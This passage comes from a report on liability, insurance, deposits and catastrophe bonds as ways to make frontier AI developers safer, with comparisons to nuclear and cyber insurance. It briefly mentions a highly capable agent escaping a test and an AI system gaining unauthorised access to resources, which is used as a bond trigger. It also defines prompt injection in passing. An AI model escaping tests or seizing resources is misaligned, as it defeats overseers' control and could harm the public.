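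A deposit may nevertheless be useful when developers are racing one another. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, such as the United States and China, that are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any mental task a person can. The player that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The outcome depends on five quantities:

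- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
- *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research.
- *D* is the loss that each player suffers if the AGI is unsafe.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying.

The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because the catastrophe hits both players. A player who expects the other to deploy compares the two payoffs, and the loss cancels out. Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds

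I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), *π* is 80%, *I* is $10bn and *D* is $1,000bn. Each player prefers to lead if AGI is worth more than $12.5bn. But if the leader counts its own expected loss from a catastrophe, it breaks even only when AGI is worth $262.5bn. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If we count both players' expected losses, deployment is worthwhile only above $512.5bn.

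For example, if AGI is worth $100bn, the leader expects to lose $130bn and the follower $200bn. Leading is $70bn better than following, although the two players together expect to lose $330bn. If *D* were ten times larger, both would expect to lose far more, but leading would still be $70bn better.

A player who thinks its rival is careless has even more reason to hurry, and a larger possible catastrophe then makes the race more dangerous. Suppose the player believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first would cut its own expected loss from a catastrophe by 10% of $1,000bn, or $100bn. That exceeds the $10bn cost of deploying, so it would go first even if AGI were worth nothing.

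Tan would break the symmetry with a liability that falls only on the leader. If the leader alone must pay an amount *K* when its AGI is unsafe, leading is better than following only when *V* exceeds

[I + (1 − π)K] ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

| Leader's private liability (*K*) | Value above which leading beats following |
|---|---|
| $0 | $12.5bn |
| $100bn | $37.5bn |
| $500bn | $137.5bn |
| $2,000bn | $512.5bn |

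*K* must reach $2,000bn before the leader will wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players. This is 2*D*, because there are two players and each would lose *D*. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but points out that smaller sums still narrow the dangerous range. A punitive award for a near miss would also fall on one developer alone. In Tan's model, a warning shot does not slow the race by itself, because it only makes both players raise their estimates of *D*. It could help if it led governments to impose liability.

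Tan wants the leader to post the money beforehand, with a custodian or through a catastrophe bond. The leader would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This is stricter than the formula, under which the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe. If a leader that deployed without a certificate were certain to lose its deposit, a $400bn deposit would have the same effect in the numerical example as $2,000bn does in the table.

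But a leader with a certificate would get its money back, so the deposit would give it no reason to be safer than the certifier required. The scheme amounts to a rule set in advance with a very large penalty. Its success would depend mainly on whether the certifier could recognise a dangerous system, which any licensing authority would also need to do.

Tan's result also depends on each player expecting the other to deploy. If each were confident that the other would wait, the leader in the $100bn case would lose $130bn by deploying and nothing by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe would again affect its decision. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 model for the RAND Corporation that both sides can restrain themselves if the expected cost of an unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, not once it is under way.

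A single government could require deposits from all the companies racing within its territory. No authority can currently demand a deposit from both the United States and China, and one that binds only one of them would not slow the other. Even a player that posted a large sum might decide that winning was worth more. Tan therefore also suggests that the winner share the value of AGI. In the numerical example, promising the follower about 49% of it would have the same effect as the $2,000bn liability, but only if the follower trusted the winner to keep the promise.

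## Does insurance make the insured safer?

A company with insurance doesn't have to set aside enough money to pay for a disaster, because an insurer can use the same capital to back many companies that are unlikely to fail at once. But insurance creates moral hazard, and legal scholars disagree about how often insurers do enough to overcome it.

### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often do a regulator's job. An insurer has to work out how likely an accident is and which precautions are worth taking. After an accident, the insurer investigates who caused it, much as a court would. Trout notes that supporters of this view can point to insurers that have written safety codes, audited their clients, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws.

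In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue against the view that insurance makes the insured safer. Trout reports sceptics' evidence that insurers often fail to control moral hazard, underprice risks to win customers, and encourage clients to tick boxes or hide information. Competition can also discourage prevention. An insurer that spends money teaching a factory to avoid fires may lose its customer to a rival, which can charge less because the factory is now safer.

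One study cited by Trout found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. Another found that insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them to avoid being sued. But even sceptics accept that specialised insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) can be good at reducing losses. Sceptics and proponents disagree about how common these successes are and what produces them.

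### How an insurer can influence a client

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of doing $1bn of harm to strangers, and would have to pay for all of it. A filter costing $5m a year would halve that chance. The table shows the company's average yearly cost, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20m | $15m |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $20m | $25m |
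| Full cover at a premium based on the company's own risk | $20m | $15m |
| Fixed premium, but the company pays the first $100m of any loss | $20m | $24m |

An uninsured company buys the filter, which saves it $10m in expected damages. A company with full cover at a fixed premium of $20m does not, because only the insurer would gain, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer cuts the premium to $10m for clients that install the filter, the insured company buys it too.

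The last row shows the effect of a deductible, the part of a loss that the client pays itself. Here the deductible would have to exceed $500m for the filter to be worth buying. Abraham and Schwarcz object that a deductible is just the absence of insurance. Trout replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour disproportionately.

An insurer can price each client's risk only if it knows what precautions the client takes and how well they work. If it can't measure how well a precaution works, it can still make that precaution a condition of cover. Cyber insurers, for example, make clients use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An insurer can also refuse to pay a client that broke the policy's terms. This discourages carelessness, but it may leave victims with nothing if the client has no money.

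Inspection helps insurers check that clients do what they promised. Some car insurers, for example, offer discounts to drivers who let them monitor their driving. In one American study, the drivers who accepted were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. Comparing monitored drivers with everyone else would have overstated the effect of monitoring, because it would have included the difference that existed beforehand.

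Insurers can also look for better precautions. American car insurers jointly fund a research institute, and insurers developed crashworthiness tests long before the federal safety agency did. They also lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Finally, an insurer can refuse to cover a client. Refusal can shut the client down where the law requires cover, but it is only an inconvenience if the client can operate uninsured.

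### Why insurance needs liability behind it

In 2025 a policy group advising California suggested that encouraging insurance might lead AI companies to take account of the harm they do to others. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on the group's draft, replied that insurance would probably not achieve this without liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for harming strangers has no reason to insure against that cost.

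Making insurance compulsory doesn't solve the problem, because the premium reflects what the insurer expects to pay out. If victims in the example could recover only a tenth of their losses, the premium would fall from $20m to $2m, and the discount for the filter from $10m to $1m. The company would obey the insurance law but still not buy the filter. Weil and Arnold list several reasons victims might not recover their full losses, including weak enforcement, federal laws that override state ones, and laws that protect companies from lawsuits if they follow certain practices. A legislature could order insurers to pay victims whom the developer did not legally owe anything, but that would in effect create new liability.

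Even when liability exists, an insurer saves as much by defeating a claim as by preventing the harm behind it. Trout considers a focus on defeating claims the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail. He favours clearer and stricter liability partly because it leaves lawyers less to argue about, which makes prevention the better investment. Insurers also have a legal reason not to offer clients safety services, since courts sometimes hold them liable for those services.

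### Trout's framework

Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but says it did not fund the research, and declares support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Not all his conclusions favour the company's current business. He sees little reason to make developers insure against ordinary product accidents, the kind of risk that AI insurers had started to cover when he wrote.

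His central idea can be written as

net regulatory effect = harm prevented by insurers − extra harm from moral hazard

If liability alone already leads companies to take the right amount of care, insurers cannot improve on it, and moral hazard may make things worse. Insurance can therefore reduce harm only if something already distorts companies' decisions and insurers can correct that distortion.

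Suppose the managers in the example wrongly believe the chance of an accident is 0.2% instead of 2%. They think the filter would save $1m, so they don't buy it. An insurer that knows the true odds would offer them a $10m discount for buying the filter, and they would accept. But these managers would not choose to be insured, because they would be paying $20m for cover they think is worth $2m. Trout therefore expects that insurance will often have to be compulsory to have this effect.

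He identifies several distortions besides overconfidence.

| Distortion | Effect on the company | What an insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot pay for all the harm | It ignores losses beyond its assets | Charge in advance for some of those losses |
| Managers stay only a few years | They neglect rare disasters | Turn a distant loss into a yearly cost |
| Rivals can copy safety research | It does too little research | Fund research that protects all its clients |
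| Companies share a reputation | It relies on other companies' care | Inspect everyone and enforce common standards |
| Companies race for customers | It favours speed over safety | Refuse cover below a minimum standard |
| It expects a government rescue | It takes risks at public expense | Bear more of the loss before the state pays |
| Buyers cannot judge safety | It earns too little by being safer | Vouch for products it has examined |

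Premiums alone would do little about a race between developers. A fair premium discount makes a developer count the accidents a precaution would prevent, but if the precaution would delay a launch by three months, the developer may still gain more by launching first. Trout therefore expects insurers to set a minimum level of safety, which may be well below the ideal.

Insurers are more likely to try to make their clients safer when they have a few large ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get far more attention than small ones. Insurers can also do more when a loss soon follows the conduct that caused it. People exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s often sued decades later, when it was too late to change the employer's behaviour by raising its premium. Criminals also make the insurer's job harder, because a kidnapper or hacker may demand more from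 a victim who has insurance.

Competition among insurers can increase or reduce their investment in safety. A monopoly insurer doesn't lose the benefit of its safety research to rivals, and a study of Swiss housing insurance supports the idea that monopolies invest more in prevention. But under negligence, courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A monopoly insurer might then prefer not to discover better precautions, because all its clients would be easier to sue until they adopted them.

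Trout expects insurance to help most against catastrophes that harm people other than customers. Customers put little pressure on a company to prevent these, and they happen too rarely for managers to learn the real odds from experience, as they can with frequent small accidents. Research on pollution broadly supports him. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have done little good and sometimes made things worse, while insurance against large spills and leaking tanks seems to have helped.

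One study he cites, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), examined underground fuel tanks after an American state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20%. The study compared two ways of paying for leaks, so it shows that priced insurance reduces leaks more than a public fund does, but not that it reduces them more than liability without insurance. The result may also depend on fuel tanks being numerous and well understood, and on a good insurer's ability to tell an old tank from a new one.

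Frontier AI has several of the distortions in the table. Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophes, citing reports that they rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research prioritized more. The survey shows that researchers think there is a problem, but not that insurers could fix it. Trout's evidence that they could is mainly what insurers have done in other industries.

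### Nuclear power

American utilities were largely unwilling to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, and insurers were unwilling to offer it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators had to carry $60m of private cover, the government promised up to $500m more, and the law capped liability for an accident at the total of $560m. The law also directed claims to the operator, so that insurers did not need to cover every supplier separately.

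Insurers pooled their money to provide the cover through what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those it rates as riskier. Its ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's reports and a separate industry safety index, so they seem to reflect actual risk.

The insurers may also have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, so a high premium may partly reflect caution instead of knowledge.

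It is much harder to tell whether insurance made reactors safer. The pool already insured the Three Mile Island plant when it had a partial meltdown in 1979. Nobody knows how many more accidents there would have been without the pool's inspections, because serious accidents are rare and the law required every reactor to have cover, so there were no uninsured reactors to compare with.

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). A utility must belong to INPO to buy cover from NEIL, which uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation. After its warnings about one plant went unheeded, INPO took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and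 the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

But the improvement may also have come from the utilities' fear after the accident, pressure from INPO, or the regulator's power to revoke their licences. NEIL also insures mainly the utilities' own plants and the cost of outages. A utility whose reactor melts down loses much more than any policy will repay, so it has a strong reason to be careful even when insured, but an AI developer may lack that reason if its system harms only strangers.

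### Cyber attacks

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking and other computer failures. Insurers started with small policies that had many exclusions, and have expanded cautiously. Most policies still have low limits or exclude catastrophes, although a few large insurers sell bigger policies and have invested in modeling and in prevention services.

Trout uses loss ratios to judge how well insurers price cyber risk. A loss ratio is the claims paid on a type of policy divided by the premiums earned, and insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60m and $3bn, but the average loss ratio for cyber policies that year was only 32.4%. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic. He notes that they have since returned to their earlier levels.

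These figures show that cyber insurance has been profitable, not that insured companies suffered fewer attacks. An insurer can keep its loss ratio low by charging too much or excluding the worst losses. Trout's own guide is that a ratio below 40% suggests the cover was overpriced. The 2017 figure also leaves out claims under other kinds of policy, such as the drug company Merck's $1.4bn claim for NotPetya under its property insurance.

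Researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without cyber insurance to find out whether it reduces harm. This is difficult because careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance, and insurers may turn careless ones away. Insurers have also only recently begun to pool their data on losses.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Trout, they find that insurers struggle to price the security of a particular company, so premiums depend mostly on easily checked things such as its size and industry. They also find that insurers sometimes make matters worse by hiring lawyers who conceal damaging information about a client's security, which makes the client harder to sue but may increase the danger. They expect pricing to be just as hard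 for AI, and expect insurers to exclude many of the risks that matter.

Trout accepts much of this, but he thinks a different kind of market could do better. Cyber insurers compete for many clients and can't study each one in depth, whereas a single insurer covering a handful of AI developers could. If those developers were strictly liable, they would also gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. But they would still gain by hiding evidence that their system caused the harm, because victims have to prove causation under both strict liability and negligence. A specialised insurer would also face the same fast-changing technology and inventive criminals that make cyber risk hard to price.

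### Terrorism and pandemics

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn, out of about $80bn in total damage. Many insurers then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. In 2002 Congress created a programme to share future losses with insurers, which brought cover back. But the programme doesn't charge insurers according to risk, and Trout cites evidence that it has created moral hazard among the insurers themselves.

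Insurers now use models of terrorism risk and charge some industries more than others, but there is little reason to think this has prevented attacks. An insurer can ask a building's owner to install barriers, but terrorists may then choose another building. Large attacks are also so rare, and governments do so much to prevent them, that any effect of insurance would be very hard to detect.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, insurers that had planned for a pandemic did much better than those that had not. Life insurers, which model epidemics and hold capital for years with many deaths, coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but some courts disagreed. These outcomes do not show whether insurance reduced infections, which life insurers could do little about anyway.

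Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they know about, even very uncertain ones, but do badly with dangers they have not thought of. He adds that governments and markets did not foresee such dangers either. This is a fair defence of insurers, but it gives no reason to expect them to notice a new kind of AI disaster before anyone else. He wants insurers, perhaps together with government, to search systematically for new threats.

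### A compulsory scheme for AI catastrophes

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed copying much of the nuclear system. Developers of frontier models would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be strict and capped. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. He thought that a cap much above $200bn would make developers do less rather than take more care.

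Making the developer exclusively liable would make insurance cheaper and lawsuits simpler, but it would also protect other companies that were careless. If an electricity company gave an AI agent control of the grid without any safeguards, it would owe nothing to the victims of a resulting accident. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent such accidents more cheaply than anyone else, especially as systems become more autonomous, but that will not be true in every case.

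In 2024 his main reason for compulsory insurance was that developers could not pay for a catastrophe. He no longer thought this the main problem by December 2025, when he worked out the insurance requirement in more detail. Under Trout's later proposal:

- The law would cover only the few developers at the frontier, and only specified catastrophic risks.
- Each would need about $2bn of cover or more.
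- Policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms.
- Insurers would need a high rating for financial strength.
- A developer could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

He contrasts this with a law that requires many AI companies to carry perhaps $100m of cover for all sorts of accidents. Insurers would compete to sell those policies, do little to study each client, and exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves, and these would be no better than the developers at noticing overconfidence.

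Private insurers would probably not offer $2bn of cover by choice. Trout expects, from conversations with them, that they would charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover and make very few offers much above $500m. He would encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a pool like ANI if the developers didn't. Either the mutual or the pool would probably have a monopoly. He prefers a mutual because it could borrow engineers from its members, return its profits to them and spend more on prevention.

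The hypothetical developer with $50bn of assets shows how little the premium might improve safety. A $1bn safeguard would cut the chance of a $500bn disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The example assumes that the insurer knows these odds and charges a premium equal to its expected payout.

| Compulsory cover | Premium saved by the safeguard | Developer's total saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400m |
| $2bn | $16m | $416m |
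| $20bn | $160m | $560m |
| $75bn | $600m | $1bn |

The developer would lose its own $50bn in a disaster whether or not it was insured, so the safeguard already saves it an expected $400m. A $2bn policy adds only $16m to that saving. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the cover reached $75bn, far above Trout's $20bn limit for commercial insurance.

The insurer could instead refuse to cover the developer until it installed the safeguard, and the developer couldn't operate legally without cover. But the insurer would be demanding a $1bn precaution to save itself $16m. A mutual owned by developers would have even less reason to do so. The scheme is therefore much more likely to get developers to adopt cheap precautions they have overlooked than expensive ones they have rejected. It would also work better for a $2bn disaster than for a $500bn one, because the insurer would bear the whole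 of the smaller loss. Trout expects that reducing the risk of insurable disasters would also reduce the risk of larger ones, but that depends on whether they have similar causes.

A mutual with very few members would also struggle to spread the risk. If five developers each paid an annual premium of 10% of a $2bn limit, the mutual would collect $1bn a year and need two years of premiums to pay for one disaster. It would need capital from its members or support from other insurers before it could start.

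The nuclear comparison is weakest on cooperation. American utilities mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost no customers by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and might not want a rival's engineers inspecting their unreleased models. Trout recognises that competition law and distrust between competitors are serious obstacles. He hopes that a legal requirement to insure would force developers to cooperate on safety and protect them from antitrust claims when they do.

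### Pricing, lobbying and public regulation

Trout responds to the objection that nobody can price AI risk by arguing that a government agency would have the same difficulty. Insurers could still require particular protections, such as defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. They could also base premiums on rough measures such as how widely a developer's systems are used. Premiums based on use would discourage developers from deploying too much, even if they gave developers no reason to make each system safer.

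The second reply is sound, but a tax on use could have the same effect without an insurer. To require particular protections, an insurer needs to know which ones work. Multi-factor authentication was already a familiar precaution when cyber insurers began to demand it. Nobody yet has an equally reliable way to stop a highly capable agent from escaping a test, and an insurer that insisted on the wrong safeguard could give everyone false confidence.

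Another worry is that insurers would lobby against any expansion of their clients' liability. Trout cites a study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby influenced them. He adds that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that courts often award more when they know a defendant is insured. But a mutual owned by the leading AI developers would represent both the insurer and the insured, and it would employ many of the people best able to advise legislators on AI risk.

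Finally, governments might leave safety to the insurer and never develop expertise of their own. Trout says this problem needs a separate study. For now, he argues that private and public regulation can support each other, as when insurers helped show that airbags worked and then lobbied the government to require them. He also argues that self-regulation in the nuclear industry has lasted partly because the utilities know the government could step in. For that threat to work on AI developers, the government would need experts who could recognise when the insurer was being too lenient.

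## Can frontier AI developers buy enough insurance?

A frontier developer can buy tens of millions of dollars of cover for its models' mistakes, but not the tens of billions it might owe after a catastrophe. Businesses that only use AI need far less. Many already have some cover because their ordinary policies don't mention AI. In 2026, however, their insurers began removing that cover.

### Cover for businesses that use AI

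A liability policy usually covers a broad class of losses and then lists exclusions. If AI isn't excluded, the policy may pay for harm caused by AI, even though the insurer didn't consider AI when it set the premium. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report.

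A business may not know what its silent cover includes until it makes a claim. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the hypothetical example of an AI scribe that invents a line in a doctor's notes, leading to a fatal misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, this is ordinary malpractice, and the doctor's professional policy should pay. If the software sent the invented line straight into a prescription, the insurer could argue that no professional had made the mistake.

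Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has published three optional exclusions for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) that let insurers avoid such arguments in general liability policies. The exclusions took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation. Another removes cover only for wrongs such as defamation, and the third applies to products a company has sold and work it has completed, according to an overview in the National Law Review. Verisk is considering a further exclusion for AI agents.

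By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review of filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The filings show what wording insurers want to be able to use, but they don't show how many businesses have lost coverage. AIG and Chubb, for example, can use Verisk's exclusions but don't have to, and Bloomberg Law still describes the rollout as limited.

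Some insurers have written their own broader exclusions. Berkley's applies to any claim attributable to the use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, this could leave a company without cover if a criminal used AI against it. A court might read the exclusion more narrowly, since American courts generally interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it.

In October, the head of the brokerage business at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that AI exclusions were a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them, though he accepted that AI agents create some new risks. Brokers are paid to arrange cover, so Marsh has an interest in keeping policies broad. But its threat may work, because an insurer that excludes AI could lose a customer's whole account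 to a rival.

AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes insurers' AI exclusions as a form of regulation. They take effect when a policy is renewed, without any legislation, and can affect a Swiss company that buys American insurance. They remove moral hazard, since a business without cover bears its own losses. But they are crude regulation because they don't reward care. A hospital that checks every AI-written note loses the same cover as one that checks none. And if the careless hospital can't pay for the harm it causes, its patients bear the loss.

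Insurers have also started to sell policies that expressly cover AI. Specialist firms include Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. The last two have links to Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large or unusual risks. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers cover some threats expressly, cover some silently and exclude others, and that a fourth group falls outside conventional private insurance.

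These firms cannot rely on long records of past claims, so they test the AI itself. Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, argue that underwriting based on such tests can create a financial incentive for safety. Armilla, which published the article, sells this kind of insurance, and the article is not evidence that Armilla's customers have fewer accidents.

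The new policies also have gaps. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. The second exclusion could be very broad, since even the developers of frontier models cannot fully explain or control what the models do.

### What the developers can buy

The largest developers have the usual corporate policies, but these were not designed for losses as large as a frontier system might cause. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50m of cover for errors by AI models. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

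Anthropic told potential shareholders much the same in its October prospectus. It warned that after a catastrophic AI incident no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to provide matching cover, according to the National Law Review. Insurers themselves say this too, although prospectuses are full of alarming possibilities, partly because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue for hiding it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share offerings who says that such long lists are common.

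Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance already did not fully cover an actual loss, its $1.5bn copyright settlement. Anthropic also disclosed that it had given some uncapped indemnities, so it could owe far more than the fees it received.

A rich developer hardly needs a $50m policy to cover ordinary accidents. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had about $131bn on hand, more than 2,600 times Munich Re's limit. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800bn on computing, so much of that money may be gone when victims need it. A small policy can still be a useful signal to investors and regulators, because the insurer may test the model before covering it. However, an insurer that can lose only $50m has little reason to spend heavily on looking for a problem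 that could cause $50bn in damage.

Insurers may have more influence through directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from having to pay claims themselves. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to pay if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. Executives who might lose their own savings would have a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them in writing. An insurer would therefore need to penalise executives for ignoring a report without penalising them for receiving one.

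### Why capacity is short

Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents. Nobody has comparable records of serious accidents with frontier AI, and what records exist go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose contributors include employees of insurers and developers, estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that rate, by the end of a one-year policy, agents could complete tasks eight times as long as at the start. Even a customer who does nothing differently might expose the insurer to a danger that didn't exist when it set the price.

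An insurer can try to manage uncertainty about a model's risk by testing the model repeatedly, covering only a particular version, or charging more. A harder problem is that many customers may suffer losses at the same time.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1m loss. It should expect 100 losses a year, costing $100m. If the losses are independent, the number will rarely be far from 100. The standard deviation is

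√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 losses

so $135m would be enough to pay every claim in more than 999 years out of 1,000. Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same model, and a single flaw either harms all of them or none.

| | Independent losses | Losses that all happen together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $100m | $100m |
| Usual year | About $100m | $0 |
| One year in 100 | About $125m | $10bn |
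| Money needed to pay every claim in almost any year | $135m | $10bn |

The second insurer has to keep nearly $10bn available for a loss that may not happen for decades. If this costs 5% a year, it comes to about $500m, or $50,000 per policy, compared with under $200 per policy for the first insurer. Each of the second insurer's customers must then pay about $60,000 for cover against an expected loss of $10,000, and many would rather go without.

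Spreading customers across several models gives the insurer only limited protection. If the customers were divided equally among three models that failed independently, the insurer would have about a 3% chance each year of losing at least $3.3bn. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Models from different providers may also share a weakness, for example because the providers trained them in similar ways.

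AI Central reports a similar view from Kevin Kalinich of Aon. He says insurers could absorb a $400m or $500m loss from one company's AI, but not a single failure that affected thousands of companies. Insurers routinely cover expensive buildings, but fires rarely destroy thousands of them in different cities on the same day. The risk of simultaneous losses helps explain why an AI developer has trouble buying a large policy.

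*Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the model underlying a customer's agent. This would make policies for ordinary mistakes easier to sell. But a business harmed by a model failure would then have to sue the developer, which typically limits its liability to a year's fees, so the business might bear most of a loss it could have done little to prevent.

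The report's contributors think that by 2030 insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover to businesses that use agents, given shared incident data, regular testing and clearer contracts. The contributors would benefit from such a market, and their forecast depends on competing insurers agreeing to share information. Even then, they don't expect ordinary insurance to cover the largest disasters.

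### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers do. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose bringing some of it into the market through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to raise, say, $500m from investors and keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If the disaster happened, the money the investors lost would help pay for the damage. Since the $500m would be set aside from the start, the payment wouldn't depend on the developer staying solvent.

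The contract has to define the disaster precisely, and Reti and Weil compare three kinds of trigger:

- A court award is accurate, but victims may wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment, but might fail to match the real harm.
- A total for AI losses across the industry avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over the others.

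They suggest combining the first two. A technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it. This would protect investors from paying for a false alarm, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

Investors want much more than their expected loss, because they could lose everything and the odds are uncertain. If *L* is the expected annual loss as a percentage of the money invested, and *m* is the extra return investors demand as a multiple of that loss, then

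coupon = *L* + *mL*

Reti and Weil assume that *L* is 2% and *m* is between 4 and 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10m a year, the total of $50m would support bonds worth roughly $350m to $500m. They think the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years, particularly if governments required developers to take part.

The public could also learn something from the coupon about how dangerous investors think the AI is. But investors' estimate of the odds is hard to separate from their dislike of uncertainty. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 4% if *m* is 2, but only 1.7% if *m* is 6. Reti and Weil suggest that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would itself be a warning. But the bonds could also fail to sell because investors didn't trust the trigger, or feared losing money on the bonds just as their AI shares collapsed.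 Reti and Weil recognise the second problem and say that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

A more basic objection is that investors know less than the developer about the risk. Suppose one developer has a 1% annual chance of a disaster and another has a 5% chance, but investors can't tell which is which. If they charge both for a 3% risk, the safer developer may decide the cover isn't worth the price. Investors who notice that only the riskier developer is buying will raise their price further. Hurricane bonds have much less of this problem, since an insurer in Florida doesn't know more than investors about next year's storms and can't make them more likely.

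Reti and Weil would therefore tie part of the coupon to a published index of each developer's safety, based on outside audits and tests, so that safer developers would pay less. On a $500m bond with *m* equal to 5, the $1bn safeguard from the earlier invented example would cut investors' expected loss from 1% to 0.2% and the coupon from 6% to 1.2%. The developer would save $24m a year, six times the $4m reduction in investors' expected loss. An expensive bond can thus reward safety more strongly than a fairly priced insurance policy of the same size.

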